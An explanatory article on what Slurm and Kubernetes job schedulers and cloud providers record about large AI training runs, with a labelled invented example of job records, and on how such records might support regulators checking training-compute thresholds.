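# What job schedulers record about large AI training runs

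## Why job schedulers keep records of AI training

A job scheduler is software that divides a computing cluster's machines among its users. It queues requests for computing time, assigns machines to each one, and logs who used what, for how long and how the work ended. Supercomputing centres have relied on schedulers for decades, and companies that train large AI models now do too. Two common schedulers are Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which Google first built to run online services. When the chipmaker NVIDIA bought SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, in December 2025, NVIDIA reported that more than half of the top 100 machines in the TOP500 list of supercomputers use Slurm. Developers of foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) also use Slurm to train and run their models.

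Operators keep these logs to run their clusters. AI governance researchers are interested in them because a very large training run should leave an obvious trace. Some proposals for AI oversight would have companies that rent out computing power look for such traces.

### Clusters and synchronous training

A cluster is a group of linked computers that can work on one task together. Each computer is called a node, and a node in an AI cluster often holds eight accelerators, the chips (such as GPUs or TPUs) that do the arithmetic. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta research clusters, one of which has about 2,000 nodes and 16,000 GPUs. Newer clusters are much larger. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that fills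 several neighbouring buildings.

The largest models do not fit into the memory of one accelerator, and one accelerator could not get through the training data in any reasonable time. Engineers therefore divide the work twice over. A group of accelerators holds one copy of the model between them, and many such groups run side by side, each on its own portion of the data. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on training with more than 100,000 GPUs, sets out a single training step for $N$ groups. Group $i$ processes its portion of the data and computes a gradient $g_i$, a long list of numbers that tells the training program how to adjust each of the model's parameters to reduce its errors on that portion. The groups then exchange their results over the network and form the average

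$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} g_i .$$

Every group applies the same adjustment, and then the next step begins. A normal step took about 20 seconds in the training that Salpekar and colleagues measured. A full run repeats these steps for weeks or months, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper that models the performance of such runs.

This is synchronous training, and it explains most of what makes large AI jobs unusual for a scheduler. The average needs all $N$ gradients, so every group has to wait for the slowest one, and a group that never delivers its gradient halts the rest. One broken node usually stops its whole group, because the other nodes hold different pieces of the same copy of the model. The remaining groups can't simply continue without the missing one, because the usual communication software fixes the list of participants at the start, and every process has to reconnect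 before work resumes. Kokolis and colleagues note that a single faulty component can leave thousands of GPUs idle.

One failure ordinarily stops the whole run, but some of the very largest runs may no longer work this way. Salpekar and colleagues recently estimated that a run on 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes, which would make stopping everything each time impractical. They built a system in which only the group with the broken part goes offline while the others continue.

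### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state that lets a run resume after a failure instead of starting over. It contains the model's parameters and the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps about them. *All is Not Lost* (2025), a paper on ways to recover without checkpoints, estimates that a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion parameters takes up roughly 700 gigabytes.

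After a failure, the training program loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved. Suppose a run on 16,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every hour and fails halfway between two saves. It loses half an hour of work on every accelerator, or 8,000 accelerator-hours, plus the time needed to restart. Saving more often would reduce the lost work, but each save can slow training.

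Operators keep checkpoints on storage that outlasts the job, so a new job on different nodes can pick up where the old one stopped. A *training run*, the whole effort to train one model, can therefore span several *jobs*, the units of work that the scheduler handles. On the Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, no job may last longer than seven days, so a run of several weeks has to consist of several jobs. The scheduler tracks individual jobs, and anyone other than the people running them has to work out which ones belong to the same model.

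### From submission to accounting record

According to SchedMD, Slurm gives users access to nodes for some period, starts and monitors their work there, and manages a queue when they ask for more than the cluster has. SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide* follows a job through these stages. A user submits a request that includes the number of nodes the job needs. Slurm's central program checks that the user is allowed to make the request and that the cluster could eventually satisfy it. The user gets a job identifier or an error almost at once.

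The job waits until it has the highest priority and enough nodes are free. Slurm then gives it an allocation, the set of nodes it will hold until it ends. Slurm chooses nodes partly by how the network connects them, which matters when thousands of chips must exchange gradients every few seconds. On clusters that permit preemption, Slurm can also stop lower-priority jobs to make room. A synchronous training job cannot do useful work without its full set of nodes, so all its parts must start together.

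A small program on each node then launches the user's processes. They run until they finish, the user cancels them, they reach the time limit, or something breaks. To end a job early, Slurm sends the job's processes a termination signal, waits a set number of seconds, and kills any that are still running. On Meta's clusters, a job that ended because a node failed a health check automatically goes back into the queue under the same identifier. If the operator has set up Slurm's accounting database, it stores one record for the job and further entries for the steps within it. Kubernetes handles work in similar stages but uses different names for the parts.

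### What operators use the records for

The most obvious use is billing. A company that rents out accelerators must know what hardware a customer had and for how many hours. Where colleagues share a cluster and nobody pays by the hour, the scheduler can use the same data to decide whose job runs next. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* describes how Slurm compares the share of the machine promised to a user with what that user's jobs have already consumed, and gives higher priority to users who have had less than their share. Slurm needs the accounting database to do this. Past use counts for less as it ages, with a default half-life of seven days, so an hour from two weeks ago counts a quarter as much as an hour from today.

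The charge for a job depends on weights that the operator chooses. In one of SchedMD's examples, a processor core counts as 1 unit and a gigabyte of memory as 0.25. A job that takes one core and 60 gigabytes is then charged 16 units, almost as much as a job that takes sixteen cores and one gigabyte (16.25). Operators can weight accelerators the same way. The charge measures what a job reserved, regardless of how heavily the job used it. That is reasonable for sharing a machine, since nobody else could use the reserved part, but it is less helpful for working out how much arithmetic took place.

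Records also help operators find faults. Kokolis and colleagues analysed 11 months of data from Meta's two clusters, covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. They studied failures mainly through the scheduler and health checks that run on the nodes every five minutes, which let them estimate how the time between failures shrinks as jobs grow. Causes were harder to identify, because when one process reports that an exchange of data has timed out, the network may be at fault or another process may have been stuck loading its next batch. They also had no reliable way to track, across all jobs, the time lost to saving checkpoints and restarting. They faced these limits even though they worked for the company that owned the clusters and had far better access than any regulator is likely to get.

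Slurm does not require operators to keep these records, so the ones that exist are those somebody found useful for running the cluster. According to SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits*, administrators can turn job records off, or have the database delete them after a set period, such as twelve months, with or without an archive copy.

### Why outsiders became interested

Several laws now impose duties that depend on how much computation was used to train an AI model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations (Ansari, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at $10^{26}$. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

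Totals like these are directly related to what a scheduler logs, because the number of operations equals the number of accelerators, times the seconds they ran, times the operations each performed per second. If each chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, a figure chosen only for illustration, 100,000 chips would need about 29 days to reach $10^{26}$ operations, and 16,000 would need about six months. A developer who uses fewer of these chips must run them for longer to reach the same total.

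Ansari found that the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures from developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Developers may have reasons not to be fully open, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions a worry that companies will keep their models just under the threshold. The California and New York laws place obligations only on developers. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a broader Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have covered providers of computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

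Before that veto, in March 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) had proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and the state, much as banks do in the control of money laundering. Many developers rent their accelerators from cloud companies, which control the hardware and already meter its use for billing, maintenance, and detecting faults and fraud. Few providers have large enough clusters, far fewer than there are banks, and few customers could fill one, so the burden would fall on a small number of firms.

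Two of the roles in the proposal concern records. As a *record keeper*, a provider would retain selected data on its customers and their use of the machines, and hand it over where the law required. As a *verifier*, it would compare that data with what the customer had declared. For example, if a developer stated that its rented machines had trained several small models and no large one, the provider would check whether the pattern of use matched. Heim and colleagues argued that providers could use data they largely hold already to establish what type of work a customer was doing and how much computation it took.

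The argument is stronger for the amount of computation than for the type of work. A provider can multiply the capacity of the rented machines by the length of the rental to get a ceiling on what the customer can have computed, even if it knows nothing about the work, and the customer can hardly falsify the bill. But the ceiling does not distinguish one huge run from a hundred modest ones. The provider would need to know the type of work, which is harder to determine. Heim and colleagues offered their scheme as a conceptual model that needed further study. Their American test case was an executive order that the US government revoked in January 2025, though their reasoning does not depend on it.

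Some leading developers run their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would extend the same duties to them, but then the company under scrutiny would be keeping its own records. A provider's records may also differ from a scheduler's. A customer who rents whole nodes can install Slurm on them and run it privately, so the provider may see one long rental where the customer's own database lists thousands of jobs.

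In a newer proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each AI company to record in a database all the computing it uses, with the GPU-hours and a description of each workload. The aim is to verify a slowdown in AI development by showing how much computing goes into making models more capable. These entries would be much closer to scheduler records than cloud bills are. Dean and Larsen accept that the basic version would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but they estimate that further auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent.

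### What the records would have to tell apart

In *pretraining*, a model learns from a very large body of data, and a single pretraining run typically uses more computation than any other kind of run. *Fine-tuning* adjusts an existing model, usually with less data and sometimes by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. *Inference* is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer customers' questions.

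SB 53 adds the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains, so a single legal total may cover jobs that look very different in a scheduler's log. Large-scale inference can occupy many accelerators without training anything, and scientists also run climate models and molecular simulations on powerful clusters.

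Job size alone narrows the search for frontier training. On Meta's research clusters, jobs with 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1 percent of all jobs but used 12 percent of the GPU resources. An inspector who looked only at the biggest jobs would have a short list, though it might still include several kinds of work. Schedulers can also log how long a job lasted, how often it restarted and whether it gained or lost nodes along the way. The question is whether the recorded size, duration, restarts and resizing are enough to distinguish frontier training from all other work.

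## What Slurm and Kubernetes record about a job

Slurm can record every job in an accounting database, and the entry stays there after the job ends. Kubernetes stores descriptions of what should be running on the cluster and what is running now. Some of these descriptions outlast the work, but routine clean-up removes them, so an operator who wants to know what happened last month needs a copy saved by another system.

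### Slurm's job record

SchedMD, now owned by NVIDIA, still publishes Slurm's manuals, and NVIDIA has promised to keep Slurm open-source and vendor-neutral. Anyone can therefore read the code that writes the records. An operator can also change that code, so the reliability of the records depends on the people who run the scheduler.

Operators read Slurm's job records with the sacct command. SchedMD's *sacct*, the command's manual page, describes more than 120 fields. Many concern processor time, memory and disk traffic, and only about twenty help much in recognising a large training run.

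Slurm records the job's number (`JobID`), its name, the user who submitted it, and the *account* it ran under, which is usually a project or team. It stores both the resources the job requested (`ReqNodes`, `ReqTRES`) and those it received (`AllocNodes`, `AllocTRES`). TRES stands for "trackable resources", which can include GPUs. For example, `gres/gpu=16384` in `AllocTRES` means that the job held 16,384 GPUs. Slurm lists GPUs only if the operator has set it to track them, but someone who knows that each node has eight can calculate the total from the node count. `NodeList` contains the name of every node in the allocation.

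Slurm records four main times. `Submit` is when the job entered the system, and `Eligible` is when it could first have run. The two differ if, for example, the user asked Slurm to hold the job until an earlier one had finished. `Start` and `End` mark the period in which the job held its nodes, and `Timelimit` is the maximum length of that period. Multiplying the elapsed time by the number of GPUs gives the GPU-hours.

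The remaining fields describe how the job ended. `ExitCode` holds the number that the job's script returned, where zero conventionally means success, followed by the number of any signal that killed it. `FailedNode` names the node whose failure killed the job, and `Restarts` counts how often the job has gone back into the queue. `State` sums up the outcome in one word. These are the most relevant states for training:

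| State | What happened |
|---|---|
| COMPLETED | All processes on all nodes ended, with an exit code of zero |
| FAILED | The job ended with another exit code or some other failure |
| NODE_FAIL | One or more of the job's nodes failed |
| PREEMPTED | Slurm stopped the job to free its nodes for another |
| REQUEUED | The job went back into the queue |
| TIMEOUT | The job reached its time limit |
| CANCELLED | The user or an administrator stopped the job, perhaps before it started |

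None of these states is a good indicator of whether the training went well. A team may let each job run until its time limit and resume from a checkpoint in the next one, so a healthy run can leave a series of TIMEOUT entries. Slurm records CANCELLED whether a researcher stops a job because the model has stopped improving or because they submitted the wrong script. If a faulty GPU makes the training program crash but the node stays up, the state will probably be FAILED, as it would be for a programming mistake.

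### Requeued jobs

A requeued job keeps its number, but Slurm starts a new record for each attempt, and sacct shows only the latest one by default. A support engineer showed this in SchedMD's *Node used for job not reflected in sacct*, a ticket from a customer who could not find a node that a job had used. The plain sacct command returned one line for job 8573, which listed it as COMPLETED on node11. Adding `--duplicates` returned a second line for an earlier attempt, listed as REQUEUED on node10.

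Slurm also resets the submission time at each requeue, so the latest attempt looks newly submitted. To tell attempts apart, SchedMD now gives each one an additional identifier, the SLUID, which is unique across the accounting system.

Hidden attempts can distort totals. Guzman (2023), in *Best way to accurately calculate the CPU usage of an account*, described this problem at Northern Arizona University, where adding up an account's processor time seemed to require going through the jobs one by one with the duplicates option. The university kept six months of records. Under that policy, the records of a four-month training run would start to disappear two months after the run ended.

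### What Kubernetes stores

Kubernetes represents everything it manages as an *object*. An object typically has a specification, which records what the user asked for, and a status, which Kubernetes updates as the object's state changes. Four kinds of object are relevant to training jobs.

A *Pod* is one or more containers (packaged programs) that run together on a single node. A large training job might use one Pod per node. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* defines five phases for a Pod: Pending, Running, Succeeded, Failed and Unknown. When a container stops, Kubernetes also records a reason, an exit code, and the container's start and finish times. A Pod never moves to another node. If its node fails, Kubernetes eventually deletes the Pod, and any replacement has a new unique identifier, even if it has the same name.

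A *Job* creates Pods and replaces those that fail. According to Kubernetes' *Jobs*, the specification includes the number of Pods, the container image (the software package to run), and usually the command and the resources each Pod needs. The status holds a start time and counts of active, successful and failed Pods. Kubernetes stops retrying a Job when it reaches a limit, which is six retries by default.

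The other two objects, *Workload* and *PodGroup*, support gang scheduling. The Workload is a fixed template, and the PodGroup is the live object made from it. The PodGroup records the minimum number of Pods that must start together and has a timestamped condition that shows whether the scheduler has placed them. Many clusters will have neither object, because both are still off by default in version 1.37 (Kubernetes, 2026).

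Kubernetes also produces two kinds of log. *Events* are short messages, such as a notice that a Job has created a Pod. The *audit log* lists requests to the API server, the central component through which people and programs read or change objects. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, an entry can contain only basic facts, such as who made the request, when, and for which object. At the most detailed level, it includes the full text of the request and the response, so the log could preserve a complete job description.

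### How long the Kubernetes records last

Events disappear first, because Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver* keeps them for one hour by default. A Job object stays after the work has finished until somebody deletes it or an optional timer expires. Kubernetes recommends that users set the timer, because a build-up of old objects slows the cluster. Deleting a Job normally also removes its Pods and any Workload and PodGroup that Kubernetes created for it.

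Kubernetes can also delete Pods while their Job still exists. According to a Kubernetes bug report, automatic clean-up begins by default once there are 12,500 stopped Pods. If a job with 2,048 Pods left all of them behind at every restart, it would pass that number on the seventh restart.

The audit log could last much longer, but Kubernetes logs no requests in it unless the operator provides a policy file that lists what to log. The operator also decides how many old log files to keep and for how many days.

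Keeping a lasting history therefore requires an additional system. *Kubernetes Event Disappears After 60mins*, a support page from the managed Kubernetes vendor Platform9, suggests saving events with a separate tool called Eventrouter. Operators can also send audit entries to outside storage as they arrive. A detailed audit log is probably the nearest equivalent to Slurm's database, since an investigator could use it to reconstruct, with some work, when each Pod began and where it ran. The log may have gaps, because in the default mode for sending entries to outside storage, Kubernetes drops new entries when its 10,000-entry buffer is full. A job with thousands of Pods can generate many requests when it starts.

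### The same job in both systems

The records below are invented. They describe a training job on 2,048 nodes with eight GPUs each. It starts on the afternoon of 5 October 2026 and loses a node early on 7 October. With the duplicates option, Slurm's records for the job might contain the following:

| Field | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 730412 | 730412 |
| JobName | run7-b | run7-b |
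| Account | team-a | team-a |
| SubmitLine | `sbatch --requeue run7.sh` | `sbatch --requeue run7.sh` |
| ReqNodes | 2048 | 2048 |
| AllocNodes | 2048 | 2048 |
| AllocTRES (GPU part) | gres/gpu=16384 | gres/gpu=16384 |
| NodeList | gpu-[0001-2048] | gpu-[0001-1376,1378-2049] |
| Submit | 2026-10-05T09:12:40 | 2026-10-07T03:42:00 |
| Eligible | 2026-10-05T09:12:40 | 2026-10-07T03:44:01 |
| Start | 2026-10-05T14:30:00 | 2026-10-07T03:51:00 |
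| End | 2026-10-07T03:42:00 | 2026-10-14T03:51:00 |
| Timelimit | 7-00:00:00 | 7-00:00:00 |
| Elapsed | 1-13:12:00 | 7-00:00:00 |
| State | NODE_FAIL | TIMEOUT |
| ExitCode | 1:0 | 0:0 |
| FailedNode | gpu-1377 | |
| Restarts | 0 | 1 |

The job number, name and account are the same in both columns, so these are clearly two attempts at the same job. The command line shows only that the user ran a script called `run7.sh` and allowed Slurm to requeue it. In each attempt, Slurm allocated all 2,048 requested nodes, which have 16,384 GPUs. In the second attempt's node list, a spare, gpu-2049, replaces gpu-1377.

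The user submitted the job at 09:12 on 5 October, and it waited more than five hours for enough free nodes. Slurm reset the submission time when the job failed, so the second submission time is the moment of the failure. The job became eligible to run again two minutes later and started seven minutes after that.

The first attempt lasted 37.2 hours and ended when gpu-1377 failed. In the manual, SchedMD defines both NODE_FAIL and REQUEUED but doesn't specify which one an attempt receives when a node fails and the job is requeued, so an investigator should search for both. The second attempt ran for exactly seven days and hit the time limit. Its exit code of zero does not mean that the training had finished, and the team probably continued it under a new job number.

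The two attempts used about 609,000 and 2.75 million GPU-hours. Anyone who ran sacct without the duplicates option would see only the second figure and miss 18 percent of the total. The total can also overstate training progress because it includes repeated work. If the last checkpoint was an hour old when the node failed, the second attempt began by repeating an hour of training, and the total counts those 16,384 GPU-hours like any others.

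For Kubernetes, suppose that the same job runs with one Pod per node and that an operator looks at it on 8 October. The cluster has the new gang-scheduling features switched on. Shortened, the Job, its PodGroup and one of its Pods might look like this:

```yaml
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: run7-b
  namespace: team-a
  creationTimestamp: "2026-10-05T09:12:40Z"
spec:
  parallelism: 2048
  completions: 2048
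  completionMode: Indexed
  backoffLimit: 100000
  scheduling:
    schedulingPolicy:
      gang: {}
  template:
    spec:
      restartPolicy: OnFailure
      containers:
      - name: worker
        image: registry.example/run7:latest
        command: ["bash", "run7.sh"]
        resources:
          limits:
            nvidia.com/gpu: 8
status:
  startTime: "2026-10-05T09:12:41Z"
  active: 2048
  failed: 1
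---
kind: PodGroup
spec:
  schedulingPolicy:
    gang:
      minCount: 2048
status:
  conditions:
  - type: PodGroupScheduled
    status: "True"
    lastTransitionTime: "2026-10-05T14:30:00Z"
---
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: run7-b-1376-x7k2p
  creationTimestamp: "2026-10-07T03:48:10Z"
spec:
  nodeName: gpu-2049
status:
  phase: Running
  containerStatuses:
  - name: worker
    restartCount: 0
```

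The *namespace* in the Job's opening lines is a division of the cluster, in this case one that belongs to a team. The two settings of 2,048 make Kubernetes run that many Pods at once and require each of them to finish. `Indexed` gives every Pod a fixed number, which the training program can use to divide the work among the Pods. The Job doesn't list the total number of GPUs, so the reader has to multiply 2,048 Pods by eight GPUs each.

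`backoffLimit` limits the number of retries, and this user has set it far above the default of six. When one node fails, the workers on the other 2,047 nodes exit with an error because they can no longer continue. Under the `OnFailure` policy, Kubernetes restarts each of them inside its existing Pod and counts every restart towards the limit. With the default limit, a single node failure would have ended the whole Job.

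The `gang` line is a request to start all the Pods together. The user chooses the image and command, and here they reveal no more than Slurm's command line did.

The start time in the Job's status is misleading because it records when Kubernetes began to process the Job, one second after the user created it. The Pods then waited more than five hours for nodes. The PodGroup records a more useful time, 14:30, when the scheduler placed the group. Kubernetes also resets the Job's start time when a paused Job resumes.

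The only sign of the lost node in the Job itself is `failed: 1`. The node's name, gpu-1377, appears nowhere, because Kubernetes has deleted the Pod that ran there and the event messages about the failure expired within about an hour. Another clue is that the replacement Pod was created almost two days after the other 2,047 Pods and has a restart count of 0, while each of the others has a count of 1. The replacement appeared about six minutes after the failure because, by default, Kubernetes waits 300 seconds before removing Pods from an unreachable node.

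Kubernetes kept the same Job throughout and replaced one Pod. It did not requeue the Job as Slurm would, and there is no second record for a second attempt. If the user deletes the Job after the training ends, Kubernetes deletes all three objects.

### What is missing

Neither system has a standard field for the model, the training data or the purpose of the work. The user makes up the job name, so `run7` identifies the job only to someone who knows what it means, and the user could just as easily have called it `weather`. The same is true of the command. An image name may be more informative if it refers to well-known training software, but the label `latest` can refer to different software from one week to the next.

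Operators can also configure Slurm to store each job's full script and environment variables (settings that the system passes to programs). These might contain the model's size or the location of its data. But if a script only starts a program stored elsewhere, a copy of the script is of little help.

The records are also weak evidence of useful work. Slurm's usage charges and its `CPUTime` field, which is the elapsed time multiplied by the number of processors, reflect only what the job reserved. Other fields contain measurements, including memory use, the amount of data read from disk, and energy use. The energy figure is accurate only if the job had its nodes to itself, as a large training job normally would. It may be the best of these measurements for judging whether the chips were busy, but it doesn't show whether the job was training productively, repeating lost steps, or producing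 results the team later threw away.

### The Acme trace

Companies seldom publish their scheduler records, but Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace* covers 880,740 jobs from two clusters used to develop large language models between March and August 2023. More than half of the jobs (470,497) used GPUs.

Each job has one row in a table. For the cluster called Seren, the lab published 13 columns:

| Columns | Contents |
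|---|---|
| `job_id`, `user` | The job's identifier and a disguised user name |
| `node_num`, `gpu_num`, `cpu_num` | Numbers of nodes, GPUs and processors |
| `type` | The kind of work within language model development |
| `state` | How the job ended |
| `submit_time`, `start_time`, `end_time` | When the user submitted it, and when it started and ended |
| `duration`, `queue` | Seconds running and seconds waiting |
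| `gpu_time` | `duration` multiplied by `gpu_num`, in GPU-seconds |

The other cluster, Kalos, has a few more columns, including the memory available to each Pod, which suggests that it ran on Kubernetes. The lab uses five end states, all of which Slurm also uses: COMPLETED, CANCELLED, FAILED, TIMEOUT and NODE_FAIL. The data has no columns for node names, exit codes, time limits or restarts, so a reader can't look up which machine caused a failure or check directly whether a later job continued the same training run.

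The `type` column is the most interesting for oversight, because neither Slurm nor Kubernetes has a standard field like it. The lab must have added it using other knowledge of its jobs. Even so, all four sample rows in the lab's description have the type "Other".

Separate monitoring tools record how hard the machines worked. In the sample the lab shows, they measured each server's processor use every 15 seconds. The full release takes up about 80 gigabytes with the monitoring files and 109 megabytes without them, so keeping this kind of evidence for years would require far more storage than keeping the job records.

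The published totals also need checking, because some include time a job spent waiting to start. One Kalos job in the sample rows held 64 GPUs for eight seconds, from 11:01:08 to 11:01:16, which is 512 GPU-seconds. The table gives 18 seconds and 1,152 GPU-seconds because it counts from when the user submitted the job, ten seconds before it started. The other Kalos sample has the same error, while the Seren samples are correct. Ten seconds would make little difference for a job that ran for weeks, but large jobs can wait for hours or days. For a job on 16,384 GPUs, each hour of waiting would add 16,384 unused GPU-hours to the total.

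## What the cloud provider sees and what only the customer sees

Shanghai AI Lab could publish data on individual jobs because it ran the clusters itself. If the lab had rented the machines from a cloud company, that company might have had only the rental agreement, the bills, and some readings of power and network traffic.

The *scheduler record* is what a job scheduler stores about each job it runs. The *provider record* is what a cloud company stores about the machines a customer rents. Both can cover the same hardware over the same weeks, but the scheduler record is organised by job and the provider record by rental. Oversight proposals that rely on cloud companies would use the provider record. How much that record contains about jobs depends mostly on who operates the scheduler.

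*Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (Canini, Benson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gap between what providers and customers can see as an engineering problem. Customers can't see how the network is laid out or which machines are free, partly because providers keep this secret for commercial reasons. Providers can't see how a training program divides its work or when it changes its settings. Two of the seven authors work at Microsoft, a large provider, so the complaint comes from providers as well as customers.

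### The customer runs its own scheduler

In the simplest kind of rental, called bare metal, the provider hands over whole servers and the customer installs all the software, including Slurm. Suppose the team behind job 730412, the invented example above, had reserved 2,100 of these servers from 1 September 2026 to 28 February 2027. The provider's books would show one customer, 16,800 GPUs and a six-month term, which comes to about 73 million GPU-hours. The two attempts at job 730412 used about 3.4 million of those GPU-hours, but nothing in the books would distinguish them from the rest.

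Heim and Egan (2023) told the US Commerce Department in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a customer who wanted more than 512 accelerators usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed the cluster for that customer. The provider therefore learns early that somebody wants hardware suited to frontier training, but it learns much less once the machines are running. If a customer rented by the hour and returned the machines after each job, the bill would show roughly when each job started and ended. A customer with a six-month reservation pays for idle hours anyway and has no reason to return the machines between jobs, so the bill doesn't show when jobs ran.

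Requests for repairs are an exception. When gpu-1377 failed on 7 October, Slurm replaced it with a spare that the customer already held, so the job could continue without the provider's help. But the customer was paying for a working machine and would eventually ask for a replacement. The provider's repair ticket would identify the machine and give the time of the request, perhaps hours or days after the failure. Such tickets are a poor guide to the number of restarts, because software bugs can also stop the whole job and machines can break while idle.

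Heim and colleagues point out that the provider controls the network even when it rents out bare metal, and it can measure how much power the servers draw. In the example, 2,048 nodes stopped training at 03:42 and could not resume before 03:51. A drop in power and traffic across that many machines should be easy to see in readings taken every minute, but hourly averages might hide it. Anyone who has only the bill for a long reservation can't see job starts and restarts, but an engineer with detailed power readings might identify many of them.

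### The provider manages the scheduler

Some providers also sell a scheduler that they help set up and maintain. Examples include Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, CoreWeave's Slurm on Kubernetes and Google Kubernetes Engine, which divide the work differently between provider and customer.

Google runs the central components of Kubernetes, including the API server, in Google Kubernetes Engine. If job 730412 ran there as a Kubernetes Job, Google's systems would store its objects, including the job's name, its command and the node that each Pod used.

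With managed Slurm, the job records the provider holds depend on where the accounting database runs. If the provider hosts it, every field in the example is on the provider's systems, from the submission command to the restart count. If the database runs in a part of the cloud that the customer controls, the provider may maintain the software and replace broken nodes without holding any job records.

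A customer can also run one scheduler inside another. When Slurm runs on Kubernetes, Kubernetes may hold only one long-lived Pod for each Slurm node, while Slurm starts and stops jobs inside those Pods. An investigator who read the Kubernetes objects would find 2,048 or more Pods that had been running since September, which would add little to what the rental agreement shows. To tell which records the provider of a managed product holds, an investigator would therefore need to know how the customer had set it up.

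### The provider runs the whole service

Canini and colleagues cite Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker as services that let customers launch training jobs through a convenient interface. The provider's software accepts the request, finds machines, starts the job and records how it ended. The provider would have the equivalent of nearly every field in the example. It would also know some things the customer did not, such as which physical machines the job used, because these services give customers little insight into the hardware.

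If the customer supplies its own program, the provider may still not know what the job is for. The provider would know more if it also supplied the training method, as some services do when they automatically choose parts of the model's design.

For job 730412, the three kinds of rental compare as follows:

| Fields in the example | Bare machines with the customer's own Slurm | Managed scheduler | Service run by the provider |
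|---|---|---|---|
| `AllocNodes`, `AllocTRES` | Only an upper limit, from the rental | If the provider hosts the job records | Yes |
| `NodeList` | All rented machines, but not which ones this job used | If the provider hosts the job records | Yes |
| `JobName`, `Account`, `SubmitLine` | No | If the provider hosts the job records | Equivalents, largely as the customer wrote them |
| `Submit`, `Eligible`, `Timelimit` | No | If the provider hosts the job records | Yes, or equivalents |
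| `Start`, `End` | No, though power readings may give a good estimate | If the provider hosts the job records | Yes |
| `State`, `ExitCode` | No | If the provider hosts the job records | Yes |
| `FailedNode` | If the customer reports the fault or the provider detects it | Also if the provider replaces broken nodes | Yes |
| `Restarts` | No | If the provider hosts the job records | Restarts that the service carried out |

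Services of this last kind give the provider the fullest records, but frontier developers probably have the least reason to use them. Canini and colleagues note that customers can't change how such a service exchanges data between machines during a job, and that proprietary interfaces make it harder to move to another cloud. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run will usually want the freedom to do both.

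### The developer owns the data centre

A developer with its own data centre has no cloud provider, so no outside company receives any of the fields. The scheduler record may be excellent, as it was on Meta's research clusters, but the developer decides who can read it.

Heim and colleagues worry that a developer and its in-house computing division would have an incentive to collude. They suggest closer supervision, whistleblower schemes or direct inspections, and compare the problem to corporations running their own banks. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that might let a regulator check how much computing took place without seeing sensitive data, but leave this to future research.

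Some partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers fall between ownership and ordinary rental. When Heim and colleagues wrote, OpenAI had a partnership with Microsoft, and Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon and Google. A provider in such a partnership may know far more about its customer's work than an ordinary cloud provider would. It may also have a financial interest in the models, which would make it a less independent source of information about them.

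### What providers already collect

Heim and colleagues sorted the data that providers might use for oversight into five categories. They drew on conversations with providers, public information, and the privacy policies of AWS, CoreWeave, FluidStack, Google Cloud, Lambda Labs and Microsoft. For most categories they also judged whether a customer could falsify the data:

| Category | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer alter it? |
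|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Potentially, since customers can fake much of it |
| Billing data | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster-level data | Power use, network traffic between nodes | Yes | Yes, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node-level data | How busy each accelerator's cores and memory are | Some do | Yes, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
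| Workload data | Code, training data, training settings | No | Not rated, since providers normally can't inspect it |

This list omits job records such as job names, queueing times, exit states and restart counts, even though a provider that hosts a customer's scheduler might have them all. The scheme treats the provider mainly as an owner of machines, which suits bare-metal rental but leaves out some of the best evidence that managed services could offer.

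Heim and colleagues also interviewed six commercial providers, large and small, between October 2023 and February 2024. The interviews indicated that providers often already collect cluster- and node-level data and use it to understand customers' workloads and improve their services. This supports the view that oversight could start from existing data, but six interviews are too few to show how common the practice is, and they took place almost three years ago.

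The interviews seem to conflict with the complaint by Canini and colleagues that providers lack insight into how customers' machines communicate, but both could be right. A provider can count the data passing between two servers without knowing that the data are gradients or which servers the training program will connect next. That count may be enough to find a congested cable but not to reorganise the customer's training.

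In an appendix, Heim and colleagues list data on how busy an accelerator is, and readings from its performance counters, as difficult to collect from bare-metal machines. The counters can show how many operations the chip carried out at each level of numerical precision. They would measure computation directly, but it would be unusual for a provider to collect them for an individual customer on any kind of rental. When bare-metal customers run their own Slurm, the provider doesn't have the job records, and the best substitutes are also hard to obtain.

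Providers may come to hold more data for commercial reasons. Canini and colleagues propose HarmonAIze, a system in which customers would tell the provider how often to save checkpoints and how much slowdown they would accept in return for protection against failures. The provider would manage the checkpoints and notify customers about failures and newly available machines. A provider that saved a customer's checkpoints would have a good record of when training was under way. HarmonAIze is only a proposal, though, and they count privacy among the obstacles.

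### Contracts, privacy and retention

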